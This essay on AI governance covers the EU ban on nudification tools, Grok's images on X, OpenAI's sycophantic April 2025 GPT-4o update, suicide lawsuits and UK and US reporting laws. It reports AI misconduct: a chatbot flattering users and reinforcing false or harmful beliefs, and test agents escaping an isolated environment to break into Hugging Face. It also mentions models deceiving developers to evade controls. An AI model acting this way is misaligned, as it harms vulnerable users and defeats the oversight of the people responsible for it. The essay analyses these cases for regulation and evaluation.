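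A provider breaks the ban if it puts a system on the market for this purpose, as with a website that offers to undress anyone in a photograph. For a general image generator, two conditions must both be met:

- Such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, and users can get them without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent such images and correct misuse that people observe or report.

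A general-purpose tool with effective safeguards is therefore legal even if somebody occasionally defeats them. The European Union's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, list safeguards such as cleaning the training data, teaching a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Under the recitals, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood, but "sufficiently" has no numerical definition. If a provider tests 10,000 prohibited requests and its system refuses them all, then by the 3/n rule, 100,000 similar requests from users could still produce up to 30 images. A regulator would have to decide whether that is good enough, and it might reasonably decide differently for images of children than for images of adults.

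Providers need to be careful about how they test, because the ban allows legitimate testing of whether a system produces child sexual abuse material only where national law provides a defence for it. To test for sexualised images of adults, a provider can work with consenting volunteers.

The ban covers users more narrowly. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so an accidental image doesn't count. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes purely personal use, so someone who alters a classmate's photograph at home would normally be liable under criminal law instead.

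The ban would have covered only part of what happened on X. It excludes realistic pictures of partly nude adults that show neither intimate parts nor sexually explicit activity. A picture that puts a colleague in a bikini without her consent can humiliate her but is outside the ban, although X's own restriction of 14 January covers it. The DSA's assessment duty is broad enough to include such pictures as a risk of gender-based violence or harm to well-being.

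| | Digital Services Act | Online Safety Act | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Very large platforms and search engines | Platforms where users share content, among others | Providers of AI systems, and deployers who make such material on purpose |
| What it requires | Assess systemic risks every year and before critical new features, then reduce them | Assess the risk of illegal content, also before significant changes, then reduce it | Keep the system off the market unless safeguards are adequate |
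| Harms it covers | A wide range, including some legal content | Illegal content, and content harmful to children | Intimate material without consent, and child sexual abuse material |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, usually whichever is higher |
| Position on Grok in early December 2026 | Case open since 26 January | Case open since 12 January | Applies only to conduct since 2 December |

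### Enforcing the old duties or adding a ban

An assessment duty can cover harms that no legislator has thought of, but it lets the company decide which risks to examine and how serious they are. X could rate a risk as low and continue. A ban takes that decision away from the company for one harm. It also lets a regulator start by testing the product. An official who can get prohibited images from a generator has good evidence before reading any of the provider's files. The two methods overlap, because a provider of a general image tool can't know whether prohibited images are foreseeable, or whether its safeguards are adequate, without some kind of assessment.

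Vergnolle doubts that adding new provisions is better than vigorously enforcing the existing ones. Child sexual abuse material is clearly illegal, so if the Commission can't secure real consequences here, she sees little hope for disputed risks such as disinformation and addictive design. She also points out that the US administration is pressing Europe to enforce the DSA less. She argues that a new ban could even make things worse if legislators treat it as a substitute for finishing the case against X.

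The member states added the ban to the Commission's November 2025 proposal in their negotiating position of March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In the comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected, Belgium supported a Spanish proposal for a ban because it would protect people in advance. According to the recitals, an explicit ban also makes providers' obligations clear.

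The best argument for the ban is that the DSA's assessment duty doesn't cover most of the businesses that sell this service. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that the ten leading "nudification" sites together had just over six million visits from the EU in October. That is far below the 45 million monthly users that make one platform "very large", so none of the sites would have to assess its systemic risks. Vergnolle's argument is strong for X, which already had the duty, but much weaker for these sites.

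The first days of the ban nevertheless give her some support. Research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament found that nine of the ten sites were still available in the EU on the afternoon of 2 December. One day is too short to judge a law, but some of the delay was predictable. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027. In late November, 81 members of the Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

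Fines may not deter the smallest operators either. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so a site with a yearly turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000. Cutting off its access to customers could be more effective, and the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of such tools.

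The amendment should make enforcement against X simpler. It gives the Commission power over AI systems embedded in very large platforms, so the Commission can now enforce both the DSA and the ban against Grok on X. But the ban doesn't apply to the pictures from January. Whether X should have assessed Grok before letting people edit photographs of one another therefore depends only on the older laws.

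## The GPT-4o update and long conversations: harms that single answers do not show

The problem with one of Grok's pictures is visible in the picture itself, but a chatbot can also harm someone through a long series of answers that each seem harmless on their own. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an unusually detailed account of how it had passed the company's checks.

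### What OpenAI checked before release

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, all changing its personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers train the model further using scores called reward signals, so that it becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that score highly. OpenAI then runs several checks on the new version.

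| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testers | How the model feels in use | Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, but also answers about suicide and health | No failure reported |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between two answers, and usage | Users seemed to like it |

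None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work wasn't part of the release process. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but mainly to track progress over time, so a bad result wouldn't necessarily have stopped a launch.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

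### The decision to launch

The GPT-4o update had good test results, but a few testers had a vague feeling that something was wrong with it. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later called this "the wrong call".

The good results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the automated tests couldn't detect sycophancy and would have given the same results whether or not the model was sycophantic. They therefore couldn't show that the testers were mistaken. But the testers hadn't named sycophancy as the problem. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and a company that stopped every update over such a comment might never release one.

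OpenAI could have delayed the update for a week and written a test for what the testers had noticed. For instance, it could have had simulated users confidently make 200 false statements and counted how often each version, old and new, agreed with them. A delay would have done little harm, since nobody urgently needed a new personality for ChatGPT.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see the model was misbehaving, and it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and user trials look good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and said it would announce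 even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

### A conversation that fails only as a whole

The flattery in the April update was easy to catch after release because users could see it in single answers. Subtler flattery might take weeks to do harm.

Daniel, an invented office worker, tells a chatbot that two colleagues stopped talking when he walked into the kitchen. The chatbot replies that this must have felt uncomfortable. He asks whether they were talking about him, and it answers that they might have been, though there could be other reasons. When he says he has always been good at reading people, it agrees that intuition can pick up real patterns and suggests that he write down what he notices. A week later, he returns with eleven incidents. The chatbot sorts them and correctly points out that eight involve the same two people. When he says his sister thinks he is imagining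 things, it replies that not being believed hurts and that he can choose whom to confide in. At his request, it then writes a polite email declining the team lunch and a kind message telling his sister he needs some space.

A reviewer who saw any one of these six answers would probably approve it. They are friendly, they contain no false statements, and one mentions other explanations. But by the end of the conversation, Daniel has turned a passing suspicion into a documented case, and he has withdrawn from his sister and his colleagues, the people most likely to correct him. The chatbot never suggested that he talk to one of the two colleagues, or that he also write down the days when nothing happened.

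The same answers could be right for somebody else. If the colleagues really are bullying Daniel, a union representative would tell him to keep a dated list of incidents. An evaluator therefore can't just prohibit these answers. To judge them, the evaluator needs to know how Daniel's beliefs and friendships change over time, and ideally what is really happening in his office.

Averages can hide this harm, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose Daniel starts out 10% sure that his colleagues are plotting against him, or odds of 1 to 9, and each agreeable answer multiplies those odds by 1.3. After one answer he is 12.6% sure, a change that few tests would detect. After ten answers the odds are 1.3¹⁰ ÷ 9 ≈ 1.53, and he is about 60% sure. A more sceptical user, who also starts at 10% but whose odds grow by only 5% per answer, would be 15% sure by then. If one user in a hundred reacts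 like Daniel and the rest like the sceptic, average confidence after ten answers is less than half a percentage point higher than if everyone were sceptical.

Daniel would probably also give the chatbot good ratings, since it takes him seriously when his sister doesn't. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement on the update, in which the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Usage data can be just as misleading. If Daniel talks to the chatbot every evening because he no longer calls his sister, a company that counts heavy use as a good sign would record his isolation as a success.

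### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many people show signs of distress when they use ChatGPT. To identify conversations with these signs, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of them and had outside clinicians review the descriptions.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per 100 million weekly users |
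|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 70,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 150,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 150,000 |

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If the shares had stayed the same, about 630,000 people a week would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.35 million would have been in each of the other two groups. Some people belong to more than one group, so the numbers can't be added to get a total.

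OpenAI warns that signs this rare are hard to count, because even an accurate detector flags many people who are fine. Suppose 0.05% of users had suicidal intent, and the detector found 80% of them but also wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 0.04% of users correctly and almost 0.10% wrongly. The resulting estimate of 0.14% would be nearly three times the true share. OpenAI published no error rates with its figures, so the figures could be well above the real numbers. They could also be too low, since some people hide how they feel.

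The figures also don't show how ChatGPT affects users' distress. Among hundreds of millions of people, many would be in distress even if they had never used a chatbot, and some may feel better after a conversation. To find out, researchers have to follow the same people over time.

### Trials of emotional reliance

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to spend 21 days either talking with a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day or playing word games. The groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The chatbot users reported a stronger wish to connect with other people on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21. It is hard to say whether the stronger wish was good for them, because people may want company more when they have become more sociable or when they miss it.

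This result is fairly reassuring about ten minutes a day for an average person, but less so about the people most at risk. If 0.15% of users become strongly attached, as OpenAI estimates, a trial of 200 people has about a 74% chance of including none of them (0.9985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74).

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a four-week trial that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers compared three versions of the chatbot (text, neutral voice and engaging voice) and three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal and open-ended). They registered their questions in advance and used standard questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

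*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that people who used the chatbot longer each day ended the four-week trial more dependent on it and with more problematic use. Both links were statistically significant, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' scores at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so long conversations may have made them dependent, or people who were becoming dependent may have talked for longer. Every group also used a chatbot, so the changes in loneliness and contact with others during the trial could be due to holidays or the season. A trial that randomly limited some heavy users to ten minutes a day would give better evidence about cause.

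### What the lawsuits allege

Courts are now considering causation in individual cases. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they claim wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, and call the death a predictable result of deliberate design choices. They also allege that OpenAI has technology to block users who seek copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Adam died two weeks before the April update, so the case is about earlier versions of GPT-4o, one of which OpenAI restored when it withdrew the update.

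OpenAI denies responsibility. In its reply to the court, it attributes any harm at least partly to "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*). It notes that its terms forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also says ChatGPT directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times and that he disguised his intentions to get around its warnings. The family says OpenAI released GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the complaint quotes selected parts of the chats without enough context.

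The hundred referrals could help either side. They suggest that ChatGPT repeatedly detected the danger, and a reviewer checking one answer at a time would count each referral as a pass. The family could reply that after so many referrals, ChatGPT should have done something other than refer Adam again. OpenAI's claim that the use was unforeseeable looks weaker because, by its own account, it tests models' answers about suicide as part of its release process. The claim may be stronger if it covers only the particular way Adam got around the safeguards.

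The case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, is closer to the invented example of Daniel. His father told KQED for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. Both are ordinary terms in ancient philosophy, and no filter would flag them. The family alleges that the chatbot moved from a book about Marcus Aurelius to increasingly dark ideas and continued the conversation after Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts.

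A California court combined twelve such cases, including Raine, in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The group had grown to 33 cases by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central issue is whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families argue, or a service, as OpenAI contends. If it is a product, the families may be able to win by proving that it was defective, without proving that OpenAI was careless. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expects the litigation could last for years. In April, a federal judge refused to pause a related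 wrongful-death case that is proceeding separately, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight others on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming without good reason that its products were safe. The states cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to make them dependent. Misleading claims may be easier to prove than the cause of a death, which depends on one person's state of mind over months.

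### Tests of whole conversations

On the day the Raine family sued, OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was strengthening its safeguards so they would remain reliable in long conversations. It said it was also looking for ways to make them work when someone expresses suicidal thoughts in one chat and later starts another.

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with the help of more than 170 clinicians and added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies to its standard pre-release tests. In automated tests, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92% for conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance.

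These gains probably overstate the progress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases where its existing models did not yet give ideal answers. The old model therefore scored low by design, and even an equally good model might have done better on those cases by chance. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers, which is still a substantial improvement. They agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of their judgements, though some of that agreement would be due to chance.

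OpenAI also tested long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. A few weeks later Common Sense Media (2025), an American group that reviews technology for families, assessed how chatbots respond to teenagers with mental-health problems. It was less favourable, concluding that "Strong single-turn performance masks multi-turn failures". The two results don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI's published chart covers requests for self-harm instructions, where the right response is fairly clear. Common Sense Media also objected to chatbots that confirm whatever a teenager says and prolong the conversation by ending their answers with questions, which is much closer to what happened to Daniel.

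Developers can test longer conversations with simulated users. One model plays a person with a particular vulnerability, the chatbot answers, and a grader reads the whole exchange. A company can run thousands of these conversations before a launch. OpenAI announced such tests in February 2026, and its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes mental-health benchmarks with simulated users who try to make the model fail. These tests can show that a chatbot keeps agreeing with a false belief, but not how many real people would come to hold that belief or lose touch with their families.

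Warning signs can also be spread over several chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some evidently contain mistakes. They also cover only self-harm and harm to others, so they wouldn't help Daniel if he never mentions either.

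OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports further improvement, with safer answers in severe cases where the danger comes from the wider context and the user makes no explicit harmful request. Like the other results, this measures what the model writes, not whether fewer users become dependent or deluded.

Legislators have also started to regulate companion chatbots. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number will be easy to check, but it is a poor measure of safety,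 because the hundred referrals in Adam Raine's conversations would count as evidence that the safeguard worked.

### Known, but not a condition of release

OpenAI has some grounds for saying it didn't foresee what happened in April 2025. Its engineers had combined changes that looked good separately, and no tester identified sycophancy by name. The company also says that people had only recently begun to use ChatGPT so much for deeply personal advice, which wasn't a primary focus of its safety work at the time.

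But OpenAI had known about the general problem for a while. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before the update, and the Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. The results of the trial with MIT, which measured emotional dependence, had appeared in March. The risk that "the model may agree with users' false beliefs" is also specific enough to choose a safeguard for, as OpenAI did when it added a test after the rollback. OpenAI had therefore foreseen this harm but hadn't required the update to be free of it before release.

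OpenAI's promise to block launches over bad behaviour is the right remedy, but the company still decides what counts as bad enough. If OpenAI wrote down that limit before each test and named the person who can stop the launch, an outside evaluator could at least check whether the company follows its own rule.

OpenAI would also need a way to measure dependence that grows over weeks, which it didn't have at launch. It could give a new version to several thousand volunteers for four weeks, keep a control group on the old one, and compare the two groups using the questionnaires from the MIT trial. OpenAI released five major updates in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks, so such a trial would take up a large part of the time between them. OpenAI would also have to report results for the most affected users separately, because an average could hide someone like Daniel. The trial would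 still miss harms that take longer than a month.

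## Acting after release: a UK committee's report, incident reporting and lawsuits

Once a product is in use, someone needs to look for the harms that trials missed and have the power to act on them. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights spent more than a year examining whether British law protects people from AI. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concludes that the law is inadequate before, during and after a system's deployment.

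### What the committee found

British regulators can't test an AI system before its release or block one they consider too dangerous, according to the committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has no statutory power, so it depends on developers' cooperation. Most laws that could cover an AI system apply only once somebody deploys it. Ofcom, for example, opened its Grok case only after the pictures had spread.

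During deployment, people often don't know that AI is affecting them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about systems that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. A worker can't challenge software she doesn't know about, and even if she finds out, she may not be able to tell why it flagged her. The committee also warns that having a human in the process doesn't by itself amount to meaningful involvement. Canada's rule that an officer must make the final decision at the top two levels would therefore achieve little if the officer approved every score.

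When a model causes harm, it may be unclear who is liable. The committee says developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and less able to find or prevent the problem. If the benefits office's chatbot gives a wrong answer about a lease, the office might be liable even though it can't inspect the model.

Regulators gave the committee a somewhat different explanation. Computer Weekly reports that they see a shortage of money and staff as the main constraint, and that this makes much of their enforcement reactive. Both explanations can be right, because more staff would help Ofcom investigate platforms faster but wouldn't allow it to refuse a new AI product.

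### A new law and an overdue reply

The committee wants a dedicated AI Bill, which would sort systems by risk and require prior approval for those that pose a high risk to human rights. Everyone in the supply chain would have to take steps to prevent unacceptable risks, with stricter duties for those who have a larger role and could cause more harm. Organisations would have to say when they use AI that could significantly affect people. A single independent regulator would set codes of practice and punish violations.

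In *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, Rijo (2026) counts 20 formal recommendations and adds that the regulator could take systems off the market. The Bill would also ban some uses of AI, such as subliminal techniques and inferring people's emotions. It would ban AI powerful enough to cause widespread, very serious harm too, for example by escaping human control.

At present, a regulator has to find a harm and show that a company broke the law. The proposed prior approval would require a company to persuade the regulator before release that its system was safe enough. This would work best against harms that a company knows about but neglects. For example, an official could have tried Grok's image tool on photographs of consenting adults and refused approval. It would work less well for a general chatbot, because the official would need a list of uses to test. The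 law would also have to define "high risk", which the EU has found difficult for products with so many possible uses.

The government's reply was due on 14 November 2026. On 1 December, Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) complained that none had appeared. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), had told another committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This general statement of policy does not commit the government to anything the human rights committee asked for. In July 2024, ministers had already promised legislation for the most powerful models.

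On 18 November, a second parliamentary committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in the UK's rules for AI safety. They include inadequate liability and a lack of mandatory incident reports, safety evidence before release and powers to halt a deployment.

### Monitoring what people do with a product

A provider can find many unlisted uses by studying real conversations. Software sorts them by subject, and staff read a sample to check whether the categories make sense. In the office chatbot example, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about five on medicines, an unlisted use. The chance that it would contain none is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1%. The evaluator could then test the chatbot's advice on medicines and add a safeguard.

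The sample has to be random for this to work. If software sends staff only the conversations that match known dangers, they will see the harms on the original list and again miss the others.

Random samples of conversations, however, include what people tell a chatbot about their illnesses, debts and marriages. A provider can remove names or let staff see only totals, but knowing that 4% of conversations were about health doesn't show whether the answers were wrong. Conversations also end before users act on the answers, so the provider won't learn whether someone who asked about combining two medicines went on to take them together. If someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, the provider normally sees nothing.

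Outsiders depend on what the company gives them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, even an official with legal powers can struggle to get data, and a university researcher would have much less chance.

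### What developers must report in three US states

Incident reports are supposed to bring some of this information to the authorities without an investigation. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) introduced them for the most advanced models. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (METR, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026, when its governor signed a bill modelled on the other two (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

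The table draws on the California law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and, for New York, comparisons by the consultancy KPMG and the Future of Privacy Forum (*SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office of the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
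| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| When the time starts | The developer discovers the incident | The developer has a reasonable belief that it happened | The developer has a reasonable belief that it happened |

In California and Illinois, a developer must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An authority that receives reports from several developers can notice when different models fail in the same way, a pattern each developer might miss in its own records. It can also compare an incident with the developer's earlier risk assessment, since both states require large developers to publish summaries of these assessments.

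The weakness is in the definition of an incident. The California and Illinois laws recognise four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one event.
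- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

Biased salary advice, Grok's pictures and Daniel's growing suspicion of his colleagues all fall outside these categories. Suicides by chatbot users probably do too, unless a court treats a harmful conversation as a loss of control. Legislators had a reason to keep the definition narrow. Chatbots give so many wrong answers that a duty to report each one would make the serious cases hard to find. But a state could reserve urgent reports for catastrophes and also require a yearly count of other injuries by type.

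Even under a broader definition, people wouldn't report a harm they don't recognise. Suppose one in five of the 50 people injured each month in the medicines example connects the injury with the chatbot, and one in ten of those reports it. The authority would receive one report a month (50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1). For the salary advice, the chance that a woman would recognise the harm is close to zero, so the authority might receive no reports even if a million women lost money.

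Members of the public can report critical incidents in California and Illinois, but the authorities have to review only the reports from developers. Both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, though Illinois will publish combined, anonymised information each year from 2029. Withholding the reports protects trade secrets and security, but other developers may wait a long time for a warning that would help them prevent the same accident.

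The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That is a good reason to begin with reports, if someone can act on them. In Britain, a report to a regulator that cannot restrict a model might change very little.

### Lawsuits and foreseeability

A court can consider a harm that no evaluator listed and no reporting law covers. In a typical injury case, the person who sues has to show that the company's product or conduct harmed them, and may also have to prove carelessness or a defect. The court can order the company to hand over internal documents. The risk of paying damages also gives companies a reason to look for harms before anyone complains.

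A judgment can take years, though, and cause is hard to prove when a chatbot is one influence among many, as in the suits over ChatGPT conversations. Small losses seldom reach court. A woman who loses €800 a year through bad salary advice might not discover the loss, and a lawyer would probably cost her more than €800. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a Democrat in the US House of Representatives has drafted a bill to make it easier to sue AI developers.

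California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, tests the method on a harm with a much clearer immediate cause. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The harm began before any public release, so a law that applies only once customers have access would have come too late. California's reporting law covers models a developer uses internally, but the break-in may not count as a critical safety incident. Nobody is known to have been injured, and it is debatable whether the agents' conduct fits the category for deception.

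The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous.

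Almost any accident looks foreseeable afterwards, because people then know which warnings mattered. The complaint cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade, but such general warnings don't show that the company should have expected agents to escape from this particular test. OpenAI's reported admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing doesn't show this either. The complaint's introduction doesn't give the number of these cases that came before the attack, or the number of tests OpenAI ran.

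A more specific allegation is that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. If dated records confirm this, OpenAI had enough information to choose a safeguard, such as stopping the tests until it had repaired the environment. A court could reduce hindsight bias by asking independent experts to read only records from before the attack and say what they would have done.

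The complaint also shows that a reporting deadline, such as 72 hours, doesn't help if the developer doesn't know there is anything to report. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also reports his statement that OpenAI has since published technical and independent reports, strengthened safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. His point about other laboratories suggests that the problem is hard to solve, but it also makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

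Bonta wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the conduct he challenges. He filed the suit less than four months after OpenAI announced the break-in, which is fast for a case of this size. The court hasn't yet decided whether his allegations are true.

### The public as experimental subjects

Monitoring, incident reports and lawsuits share an ethical problem. They provide information only after a company has exposed people to a risk, possibly without their consent.

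In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the Dutch philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. He treats introducing such a technology as an experiment on society and sets out sixteen conditions for doing so responsibly. There should be no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge. Those in charge should limit the risks, expand gradually, monitor the results and be willing to stop. The people exposed should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw, and a democratically legitimate body should approve it. Vulnerable people need extra protection if they take part at all. Any harm should be reversible, and victims should receive compensation if it isn't.

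OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o met some of these conditions, because the company tried it on a small group first and withdrew it within days. But no public body approved the update, and people in a mental-health crisis could receive the same flattering answers as everyone else. Grok's image tool is harder to defend. Like Hugging Face, the people in the photographs had never agreed to take part in an experiment and couldn't withdraw from it.

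Klenk cites Mollen (2025) on "experimenting" with generative AI outside the laboratory. Mollen accepts that researchers can learn things from real use that they can't learn in controlled conditions, but argues that such research has difficulty meeting the ordinary principles of research ethics, including avoiding harm and sharing risks and benefits fairly.

Companies can reply that they can learn about some effects only by releasing a system. Nobody can measure how a chatbot changes a labour market before workers use it, and a ban on release would deprive people of its benefits. Klenk points out that generative AI can support people when no human help is available. For effects like those on the labour market, a gradual release with monitoring satisfies van de Poel's condition that there be no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge.

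This defence covers fewer cases than it might seem to, because some problems can be found without exposing the public to them. X could have tested Grok's image tool on volunteers' photographs, and OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy with simulated users.

The defence is weakest when a harm can't be undone. Suppose a chatbot harms one user in 100,000, and the company first tries it on 1,000 people. The trial has a 99% chance of finding nothing (0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99). If the company then launches the chatbot to 100 million people, it will harm about 1,000 of them. The company can correct the fault and repay them if each loses €50, but if they die, it can protect only later users.

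Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't fully protect even people who start using the model later. It could instead run the model on its own computers and offer access for a year before publishing the weights. People would get many of the benefits during that year, and the developer could still withdraw the model if monitoring revealed a serious harm.
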